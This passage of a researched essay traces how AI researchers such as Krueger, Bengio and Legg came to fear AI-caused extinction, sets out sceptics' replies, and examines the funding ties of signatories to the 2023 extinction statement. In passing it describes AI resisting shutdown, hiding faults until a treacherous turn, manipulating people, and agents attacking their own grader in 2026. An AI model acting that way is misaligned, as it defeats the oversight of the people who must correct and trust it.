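David Krueger says he was the second person ever to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. Nobody can verify the ranking, but he was certainly early. As an undergraduate he had met a fan of Ray Kurzweil who convinced him that AI would be the most important event in history, and he knew that people in obscure parts of the internet argued it might be fatal. He thought such AI was probably a century away. Then in late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks, saw that deep learning worked, and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors.

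In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger recalls assuming that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". Holden Karnofsky had assumed the same, and Krueger got much the same result when he tested the assumption from inside a leading laboratory. A few of his colleagues looked forward to machines replacing humanity, but most had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were mad. He attributes this neglect to several rounds of hype that had ended in disappointment, after which researchers narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks and stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, the researchers dismissed them as ignorant.

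Bostrom's *Superintelligence* forced Bengio's laboratory to discuss the danger of AI. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people who worried had read too much science fiction. Bengio played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticizing the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. During those weeks Bengio also objected that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

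Krueger has an interest in having been right early and alone, and his memory of who mocked him may be selective. But he has published the email with which he entered the argument, and it is more careful than his stories about it. In it, he concedes that nobody has proved that an AI would seek power by default, and he recommends a series of LessWrong interviews in which AI researchers gave their opinions of the risk. So he was reading the rationalist community's material by 2015, although he was never quite convinced by its claim that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. He thought people might recklessly or negligently build one that did.

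Any ties Krueger had to EA came later. He entered the field because of the risk, years before Open Philanthropy funded his research at the University of Cambridge.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's own account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, starts several years after the argument with Krueger, when he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not "fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and his laboratory's systems were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

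When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found them, but within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought it likely that OpenAI had achieved this mainly with more computing power and data. This mattered especially to him because he had spent more than two years on a different method for improving reasoning. If scale alone could go this far, and his method or someone else's could supply the rest, human-level AI might be close. He shortened his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

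That spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes him as saying on 5 April, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago." He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

The broad story is well supported, but its details vary between accounts. Time reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he first encountered ChatGPT, while he writes that he began by looking for its mistakes. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his range of 5 to 20 years with 95% confidence rather than 90%, and his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years instead of decades to centuries. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,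 Andrew Ng's education company, repeated the claim. Bengio says he never made the statement. These discrepancies don't affect the main point, but they are a reason not to rely on exact wording or on the order of events within a few months.

Bengio's silence about the 2015 thread is more important. He thanks Krueger among 15 people at the end of his essay, without saying what for. People explaining a change of mind naturally mention what finally moved them and forget the arguments they resisted, even if those arguments helped them see what ChatGPT implied. Bengio allows for this kind of error, writing that cognitive biases "are most likely still involved" in his thinking. He also writes that he often thinks about his grandson, who was then 20 months old.

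Unlike Hinton, Bengio had a tie to EA before he changed his mind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million over four years for safety research by his institute and colleagues at McGill University. By his account, he spent those years "looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes, so the grant did not persuade him, though it may have kept safety researchers near him. EA money had also supported Russell's centre for three years by the time Russell's *Human Compatible* appeared. EA therefore had some part in bringing the book's argument to Bengio, who read it but was not much alarmed until AI systems improved.

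In 2024, "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", a paper in *Science* with Bengio as first author and 24 coauthors, including Hinton, Russell and Krueger, urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio also chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned. In February 2025, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", by Bengio and colleagues, proposed an alternative to agents called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. Developers could also use it as a check on agents, by having it estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in 2012 when he asked why anyone should build agents instead of tools.

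### Who pays for LawZero

Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy is an EA funder. Tallinn and the institute belong to the wider circle of people worried about existential risk, and Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. In August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that brought its total funding to more than $35 million.

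On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it, several times the total it had raised before. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use the money to open an office in Berlin and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada.

A critic can fairly say that EA money helped start LawZero. But it can't explain Bengio's fear, which began two years earlier. If the governments pay close to the full amount, EA money will soon be a small part of LawZero's budget.

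### Legg and Sutskever

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, described his worry about AI in his 2008 thesis. In a 2011 interview for the LessWrong series that Krueger later recommended, he estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Asked how likely it was that badly built AI would cause extinction soon after that, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Legg reached his view before EA existed, through theory and reading, helped by contact with the Singularity Institute's circle. Surprise at AI's capabilities can't explain it, because in 2011 neural networks could not yet reliably name the objects in a photograph.

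Ilya Sutskever, who was Hinton's student, became OpenAI's research director when it started in December 2015, and later its chief scientist. The best evidence of his early views is an email of 2 January 2016, which OpenAI published in 2024 during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Sutskever was responding to an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that OpenAI's plan to share its research might be dangerous. He summarized Alexander's concern that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

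Sutskever therefore took a rationalist's argument seriously within weeks of helping to found OpenAI, although the email doesn't show how likely he thought disaster was, and a company might have other reasons to keep its research secret. OpenAI accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy the following year. In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

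Two months earlier, Hinton had told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he spoke regularly with his former student Sutskever and that Sutskever was quite concerned. Either may have influenced the other, but neither has described this in detail, and others can check little of what they said in private.

### Surprise, reading and persuasion

Researchers could come to worry about AI catastrophe after being surprised by what AI systems could do, reading arguments about the risk, or being persuaded by students and colleagues.

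| Researcher | Worried by | Route with the best evidence | EA tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2008 | Theory and written arguments | None at the time, since EA did not exist |
| Krueger | 2012–13 | Surprise at deep learning, added to arguments he already knew | After: research funding |
| Sutskever | 2016, to some degree | Written arguments, tentatively | After: OpenAI's 2017 grant |
| Bengio | Early 2023 | Surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4, after years of hearing the arguments | Before and after: 2017 and 2025 grants |
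| Hinton | Early 2023 | Surprise at language models and at how well digital copies share knowledge | None known |

The researchers who worried early did so mostly because of arguments, but Hinton and Bengio, the two most famous converts, became worried because of what AI systems could do. This is what one would expect if many researchers accepted, or half accepted, that a superintelligence would be dangerous but thought it too distant to matter until ChatGPT made them think it might be closer.

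The evidence for persuasion by colleagues is the weakest, but this influence is also the hardest to detect. Scientists like to think that evidence changes their minds, and few will say in an interview that a friend's persistent arguments did. Karnofsky is unusual in having admitted that his social circle played some part in his change of mind. Bengio heard the case for worrying about AI from Krueger and Russell for eight years and was still unpersuaded at the end of 2022, so their arguments alone were not enough. Without them, though, he might have seen ChatGPT only as an impressive achievement.

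### Researchers who saw the same progress and disagreed

LeCun had nearly all the same influences as Hinton and Bengio. He worked with Hinton early in his career, shared the 2018 Turing Award with both and ran AI research at Meta while language models were rising to prominence. Lambert wrote in the New Statesman that the three were divided and that LeCun expected AI to bring positive change.

LeCun's main argument is that an AI would have no drive for survival or power unless someone built it in. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone brings no such desire. Russell replied, in an online debate that Bengio joined, that nobody has to build in a drive for survival, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't do it if it has been switched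 off, so staying on serves its goal. LeCun thought that engineers would notice such behaviour in weak machines and correct it, as they made jet engines safe by improving them over many years. This answers Russell if AI advances slowly and the faults are visible, but not if a system hides its faults, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

LeCun also thinks that language models are a dead end, because they learn from text, lack a model of the physical world and can't plan. The full claim was easier to defend in 2023, when the models made elementary mistakes, than it is now that they prove new theorems. He hasn't softened much, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build AI around models of the world. His argument about motives doesn't depend on his view of language models, since a machine that is brilliant at mathematics might still have no wish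 to take over.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the machine in Russell's examples makes sense. Responding to his book in *The New York Times* in 2019, she argued that a system that understood enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to know that nobody wants it to fix the climate by killing everyone. She thinks people treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be increased without limit, when in living things it is tied to a body, a culture and particular goals. In his FAQ, Bengio grants that a very capable AI may understand what people want, but replies that "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want". Confidence tricksters, for example, understand their victims well. His reply counters the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't address Mitchell's other claim, that nobody has shown that a superintelligence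 of the kind Bostrom describes can exist.

In June 2023 Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat. Mitchell and LeCun, who argued that it is not, moved the audience vote a few points in their direction, but about two thirds still thought it was.

Ng encountered the arguments even earlier. He published on inverse reinforcement learning with Russell in 2000 and sat on the AI association's panel in 2008 and 2009. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After Hinton's resignation he sought out both Hinton and Bengio to hear their reasons. He then said that researchers should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, but he still could not see how AI would kill everyone. Later that year he gave GPT-4 a pretend command that would start a nuclear war, told it that people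 cause carbon emissions, and asked it to reduce emissions. It never used the command. The test shows that GPT-4 had absorbed some common sense, which supports Mitchell's view, but it is weak evidence about more capable agents under pressure to score well, such as the ones that attacked their own grader in 2026. Ng also accused large companies of promoting fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their competitors, an accusation David Sacks later repeated.

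Some of Bengio's nearest colleagues disagreed with him too. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, has three authors from Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal, and one from Google. They accept that a superintelligence could cause human extinction but think it very unlikely. They argue that more intelligent species don't automatically wipe out less intelligent ones, and that less intelligent species can cause extinctions too. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants helped to destroy three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They also argue that an AI would have every reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them for its chips, electricity and repairs. It could do without them only after the whole economy had been automated, from mines to chip factories, and people would have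 many chances to intervene before then. In their view, talk of extinction also distracts from surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs.

The point about dependence is a good one, and it makes a sudden takeover harder to imagine. Bengio answers that an AI could pay or manipulate people to act for it, and that criminals might do well-paid work without knowing who was paying. Dependence could also give a machine a reason to delay a takeover. The plants are an awkward example for sceptics because they caused a mass extinction without hostility or intelligence, by changing the atmosphere. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent superintelligence might likewise wipe out people.

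Bengio's FAQ offers a way to find out where two people disagree. He asks for four probabilities: that within 10 years a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI (A); that, if so, someone will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic (B); that someone will make one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C); and that existing defences will protect us anyway (D). The chance of catastrophe, which for him includes severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as mass death, is then roughly

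P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The values below are invented to show how it behaves.

| Opinion | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Thinks superhuman AI is far off | 5% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Trusts people to intervene in time | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% | 2.4% |

Doubt about just one of the four numbers is enough to cut the estimated risk tenfold, which helps to explain why people who agree about nearly everything else can differ so much in how worried they are. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they may not be, and nobody has good data for any of the numbers. But it does show which sceptics should change their minds in response to a given piece of evidence. Bengio once held the second opinion in the table, and he changed his mind after ChatGPT altered his estimate of A. Richards and colleagues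 base most of their case on D, so a better language model gives them little reason to reconsider.

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell were still sceptics at the end of 2025. That year Ng said that people had overhyped AGI, and Mitchell questioned whether the new "reasoning" models really reasoned. Both did so before the mathematical results that impressed Hinton in 2026. People on each side also have a stake in their position. LeCun and Ng have companies to run, and Bengio has a non-profit whose purpose depends on the danger being real, though Hinton gave up a senior job at Google to speak about the danger. The sceptics' disagreement is at least good evidence that people can understand deep learning without coming to fear it.

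## Who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and what ties did they have?

On 30 May 2023 more than 350 people who worked in AI signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, got most of its known funding from effective altruist donors. The most prominent signatories had much weaker ties to the movement. None of the first twenty is known for identifying as an effective altruist, though six are linked to the movement through grants. The signatures are good evidence that eminent researchers were willing to mention extinction in public, but we can infer little from them about how likely those researchers thought it was.

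### Twenty-two words

The signatories endorsed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

David Krueger, who had argued with Bengio about extinction in 2015, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the statement. He also said that for most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the one-sentence statement and collected the signatures.

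Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, why the statement was so short. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific dangers or what to do about them. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

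The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. People who received it later could see that they would be signing alongside distinguished people, so the 350 signatures were not all independent judgements. But if Krueger is right about the taboo, the earlier silence did not reflect independent judgement either, because worried researchers had a reason to keep quiet.

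According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified each signatory by email or personal contact. This was slow, and one commenter on the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* complained that people he had asked to sign could not find their names on the list. Another commenter thought the statement's minimal wording had been essential, because every extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse.

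### The organiser and its money

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Hendrycks clearly belongs to the ML research community. He devised a component that many neural networks use and helped create MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models. He also has an EA tie of the weakest grade. SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, lists an Open Philanthropy fellowship among his sources of research support.

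His centre depended on EA money much more than he had. The table combines the grants in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* with a transfer that Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes. FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and he was one of the movement's largest donors until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

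| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX | At least $6,500,000 | Not stated |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant", about a year's running costs |

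Open Philanthropy awarded four grants totalling about $12.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that collected the signatures. It awarded $10.6 million of that before the statement appeared. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the $4 million grant to April 2023, a month before the statement. That grant was for general support, so its timing doesn't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy commissioned the statement.

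VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI, the 4th top research lab* put Open Philanthropy's share of the centre's funding at over 90%. That figure must leave out the FTX money, because if the centre had counted it, Open Philanthropy's share of the total up to May 2023 could not have exceeded about 62%. The correction doesn't weaken the critics' case, since both donors were part of the same movement. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sought a subpoena to learn more about the payments, as part of a wider search for money that had left the exchange.

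Hendrycks says he is not an effective altruist. The forum post *Dan Hendrycks and EA* questions this, noting that he went through the 80,000 Hours career programme and took millions of dollars from EA funders. But people can use a movement's careers advice and money without sharing its beliefs, and Hendrycks has since attacked one of the philosophies behind it. In an essay on what its title calls "suicidal compassion", published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, he argued that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might risk human extinction to create a cosmos full of blissful machines.

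### Professors, executives and a former prime minister

Academic computer scientists and employees of AI companies made up much of the list. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, both signed. So did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Steve Omohundro and Shane Legg, who had both published warnings about AI in 2008, also signed.

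Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the AI association's sceptical panel of 2008 and 2009, also signed, as did at least three other members: David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. Fourteen years after its report, at least a fifth of the panel called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. McAllester already expected machines to improve themselves, so he may not have changed his mind much, but the two chairs' views had shifted far from the tone of their report.

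A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives each signatory's job. More than 50 people listed Google DeepMind as an employer, about 25 OpenAI and 15 Anthropic. At least five worked for Open Philanthropy, including Holden Karnofsky, and three more for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in the effective altruism (EA) tradition. William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Dustin Moskovitz also signed. Effective altruists were well represented, but several times as many signatories came from DeepMind as from these two EA organizations combined.

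A signatory's listed employer is only a rough guide to their ties. Victoria Krakovna is listed as a DeepMind research scientist, but she had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The centre's own labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", don't separate the ML community from everyone else either. The centre lists a director of marketing science at Meta under "AI Scientists" and a Harvard professor of computer science under "Other Notable Figures".

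Many signatories had no professional connection with AI. They included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the musician Grimes, a former president of Estonia and a former prime minister of Nepal. Their names helped the statement get news coverage, but their signatures are not evidence of what AI researchers think.

At least five academics in China signed: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University. Researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance also signed. The five academics' signatures are some evidence against the view that American donors manufactured the worry, because none of the five has a known EA grant and they worked under a government with its own AI ambitions.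 However, the list doesn't show who invited them. Another signatory was Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. Five professors are also too few to represent the many thousands of AI researchers in China.

The best-known people who did not sign were sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. The centre noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had signed.

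### Grading the first twenty names

The number of signatories with EA ties depends on what counts as a tie. The first twenty names on the Center for AI Safety's list, as ordered in January 2026, are a convenient example. The grades below are the author's own judgments, based on what is publicly known about each person's statements, work history and grants.

| Signatory | EA tie |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Led research with a grant: Open Philanthropy funded safety work at his institute from 2017 |
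| Dawn Song | Led research with a grant: Open Philanthropy funded her work on protecting AI systems from hostile inputs |
| Anca Dragan | Led research with a grant: she was one of the first senior researchers at Russell's Berkeley centre |
| Sam Altman | Led a funded organisation: he co-chaired OpenAI when it took $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Led part of a funded organisation: he was OpenAI's research director at the time |
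| Dario Amodei | Led part of a funded organisation: he ran safety research at OpenAI, and he also advised Open Philanthropy |

The other fourteen have no known tie of these kinds. They are Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, Ya-Qin Zhang, Igor Babuschkin, Shane Legg, Martin Hellman, James Manyika, Yi Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan, Albert Efimov, Alvin Wang Graylin and Jianyi Zhang.

Amodei is the hardest to grade. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it named him as a technical adviser and disclosed that he shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Advising a fund is a closer tie than receiving a grant from it, but not as close as working for it. Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and the grades are based on what people say about themselves.

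The organisers chose the order of the names and later changed it. The day after publication, Loosley (2023) copied out the first fourteen names in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, a post to an Australian mailing list. The centre later inserted six more among them: Lieu, Gates, Babuschkin, Efimov, Graylin and Jianyi Zhang. None of the six has a known tie, so adding them lowered the share of names with one.

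| What counts as a tie | First 14 names, May 2023 | First 20 names, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling oneself an effective altruist | 0 | 0 |
| That, or working for an EA organisation | 0 | 0 |
| Either of those, or leading research with an EA grant | 3 (21%) | 3 (15%) |
| Any of those, or helping to lead an organisation that took an EA grant | 6 (43%) | 6 (30%) |

If advising a fund counted as working for it, Amodei would raise the counts in the second and third rows by one each. Counting Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind would also add Hassabis and Legg, bringing the total with a tie to eight of the original fourteen. A critic could then accurately say that most of the leading signatories had links to EA or its allies, although none did under the strictest definition.

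The ties become stronger further down the list. The twenty names starting with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, include Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. At least seven others in that group, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, ran or helped to run research organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. The first twenty names on the list are therefore not representative of the whole. The organisers led with the people they most wanted readers to notice, and they had good reason to choose famous scientists over their own allies.

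Looking only at grants and jobs also leaves out personal connections. Song had been one of Hendrycks's doctoral supervisors at Berkeley, so he may have asked her to sign. That wouldn't make her an effective altruist, but it may explain why her name was sixth on the list better than any grant does.

### What a signature means

Signatories didn't have to give a probability of extinction. Someone who put it at 50% could sign, but so could someone who put it at 1%, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, several times the toll of Covid-19. The list therefore doesn't show which researchers expected a disaster and which thought a remote chance of one deserved some attention.

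Signing the statement did not always mean believing in the risk. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and then saw the headlines. Two days after the statement came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war as something to take seriously without panic, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He resolved not to sign group statements again. A LessWrong commenter had just written that none of the signatories could now take back what they had said, and later had to soften the claim.

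Schneier also quoted a criticism by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They concluded that more urgent harms deserved more weight. They offered no survey of the signatories, and their guess was wrong for some, including Bengio, who had already come to think that human-level AI might be close.

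The closest thing to a survey of signatories covers an earlier document, the "pause letter". In this open letter, published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the first signatories why they had signed, for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

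The two students wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and the rest filled in forms. The participants included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, and each approved how the paper presented their opinions.

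Very few had signed the letter because they expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the letter might have a public impact. Others wanted regulators to act or hoped to give cautious companies cover. They all thought AI companies were moving too fast.

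A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. They talked more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with the immediate danger. A few shared the institute's main fear. James Koppel, a programmer who teaches other programmers, worried most about existential risk, and Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, thought there might be "one shot at getting something right".

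Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was small and biased. They can't say what share of all the signatories feared extinction, and people who answer students' emails may have more to say, or more reservations, than people who don't. But the study is enough to show that not everyone who signed the pause letter feared extinction.

Its findings apply only partly to the May 2023 statement. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and automated jobs as well as loss of control, so people could sign it for many reasons. The May statement named only extinction as a risk from AI, which gave a person worried solely about disinformation less reason to sign. Schneier signed anyway, focusing on the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

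Two of Struckman's interviewees signed both documents. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI, was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons. Barto recalled that the final section of his textbook cites Norbert Wiener on machines that do what people specify instead of what they want. "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for," Barto said. So at least one of the field's most eminent signatories could explain the problem with a warning Wiener published half a century before effective altruism began.

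### What the company heads had to gain

Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei ran companies racing to build the technology, and they had several possible reasons to exaggerate its dangers. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could impress investors. Talk of future extinction might distract people from present harms, such as biased or false answers. And strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more than large ones, as Ng and David Sacks later alleged. Altman had told the Senate that same month that governments should intervene, and he supported requiring licences for the makers of the largest models.

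Company interests and EA funding, even together, can't explain the whole list. Of the first twenty signatories, eight worked for companies: Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Sutskever, Babuschkin, Legg, Manyika and Graylin. Three more, Bengio, Song and Dragan, had grants. Excluding all eleven removes several people whose concern was probably sincere, but it still leaves nine, six of whom the centre lists as AI scientists: Hinton, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan, Efimov and Jianyi Zhang. Hinton had just given up his job at Google.

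Some executives, such as Legg, had also been worried before they had anything to sell. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These executives could still have had a commercial motive in 2023 as well as a real fear.

A better reason for caution is that the heads of AI companies who signed in May 2023 committed themselves to nothing. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes open letters that demanded more. In 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott a South Korean university that they believed was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop them. That year more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it. But when California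 legislators proposed safety duties for developers of the largest AI models in 2024, the year after the statement, OpenAI opposed the bill.

### The 2025 and 2026 statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked people to sign a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement and public support for going ahead. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, though all three had signed the 2023 statement.

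The professors also supported the much stronger demand for a ban, but the company heads did not. The executives' absence fits the suspicion that they signed in 2023 because it required little of them. It also fits a sincere belief that AI is dangerous but that a ban would be unworkable or would hand the lead to somebody worse.

The 2025 list was also politically broader. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed, along with Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. That group can hardly be called a branch of effective altruism, though the institute that brought them together came from the wider circle of people concerned with existential risk. Like the philosophers and musicians who signed in 2023, most of these signatories show how far the worry had spread but not what researchers believed.

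The Center for AI Safety organised another statement on 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In its newsletter, the centre reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

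People who dismiss the risk of extinction could also sign this statement, so its signatories can't be added to those on the earlier lists to count who is worried about extinction. The list is more useful as evidence about its organiser. White House officials and their allies had spent the autumn presenting Anthropic and the safety organisations as parts of one EA network. But the organiser, which had been funded largely by EA money, was attacking Anthropic, the company those critics put at the centre of that network.

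The centre was also attacking effective altruism (EA). The day after the statement, AI Frontiers, a magazine the centre launched in 2025, published Williams's essay criticising EA's closeness to the AI companies. Williams wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead. Publishing the essay doesn't prove that the centre agreed with it, but Hendrycks had already made a similar attack in the magazine under his own name.

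By then Open Philanthropy's support had probably run out. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes the last listed grant as enough for approximately one year. The centre's later hostility shows that EA money did not secure its lasting loyalty, but this is weaker evidence about May 2023, when the centre still depended on that money. Hendrycks also became a safety adviser in 2023 to Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). He had little to gain financially, but a critic who counts every tie to EA would also have to count his tie to xAI.

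## What do surveys show about machine-learning researchers in general?

Researchers choose whether to sign a statement, so a list of signatories can't show what most of them believe. Surveys are better evidence because the organisers choose whom to ask. Machine-learning researchers asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad typically answer 5%. Only about 3% name extinction as their biggest worry about AI, and many more name misuse, but a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse.

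### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking mostly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) gives the fullest account of the last two rounds.

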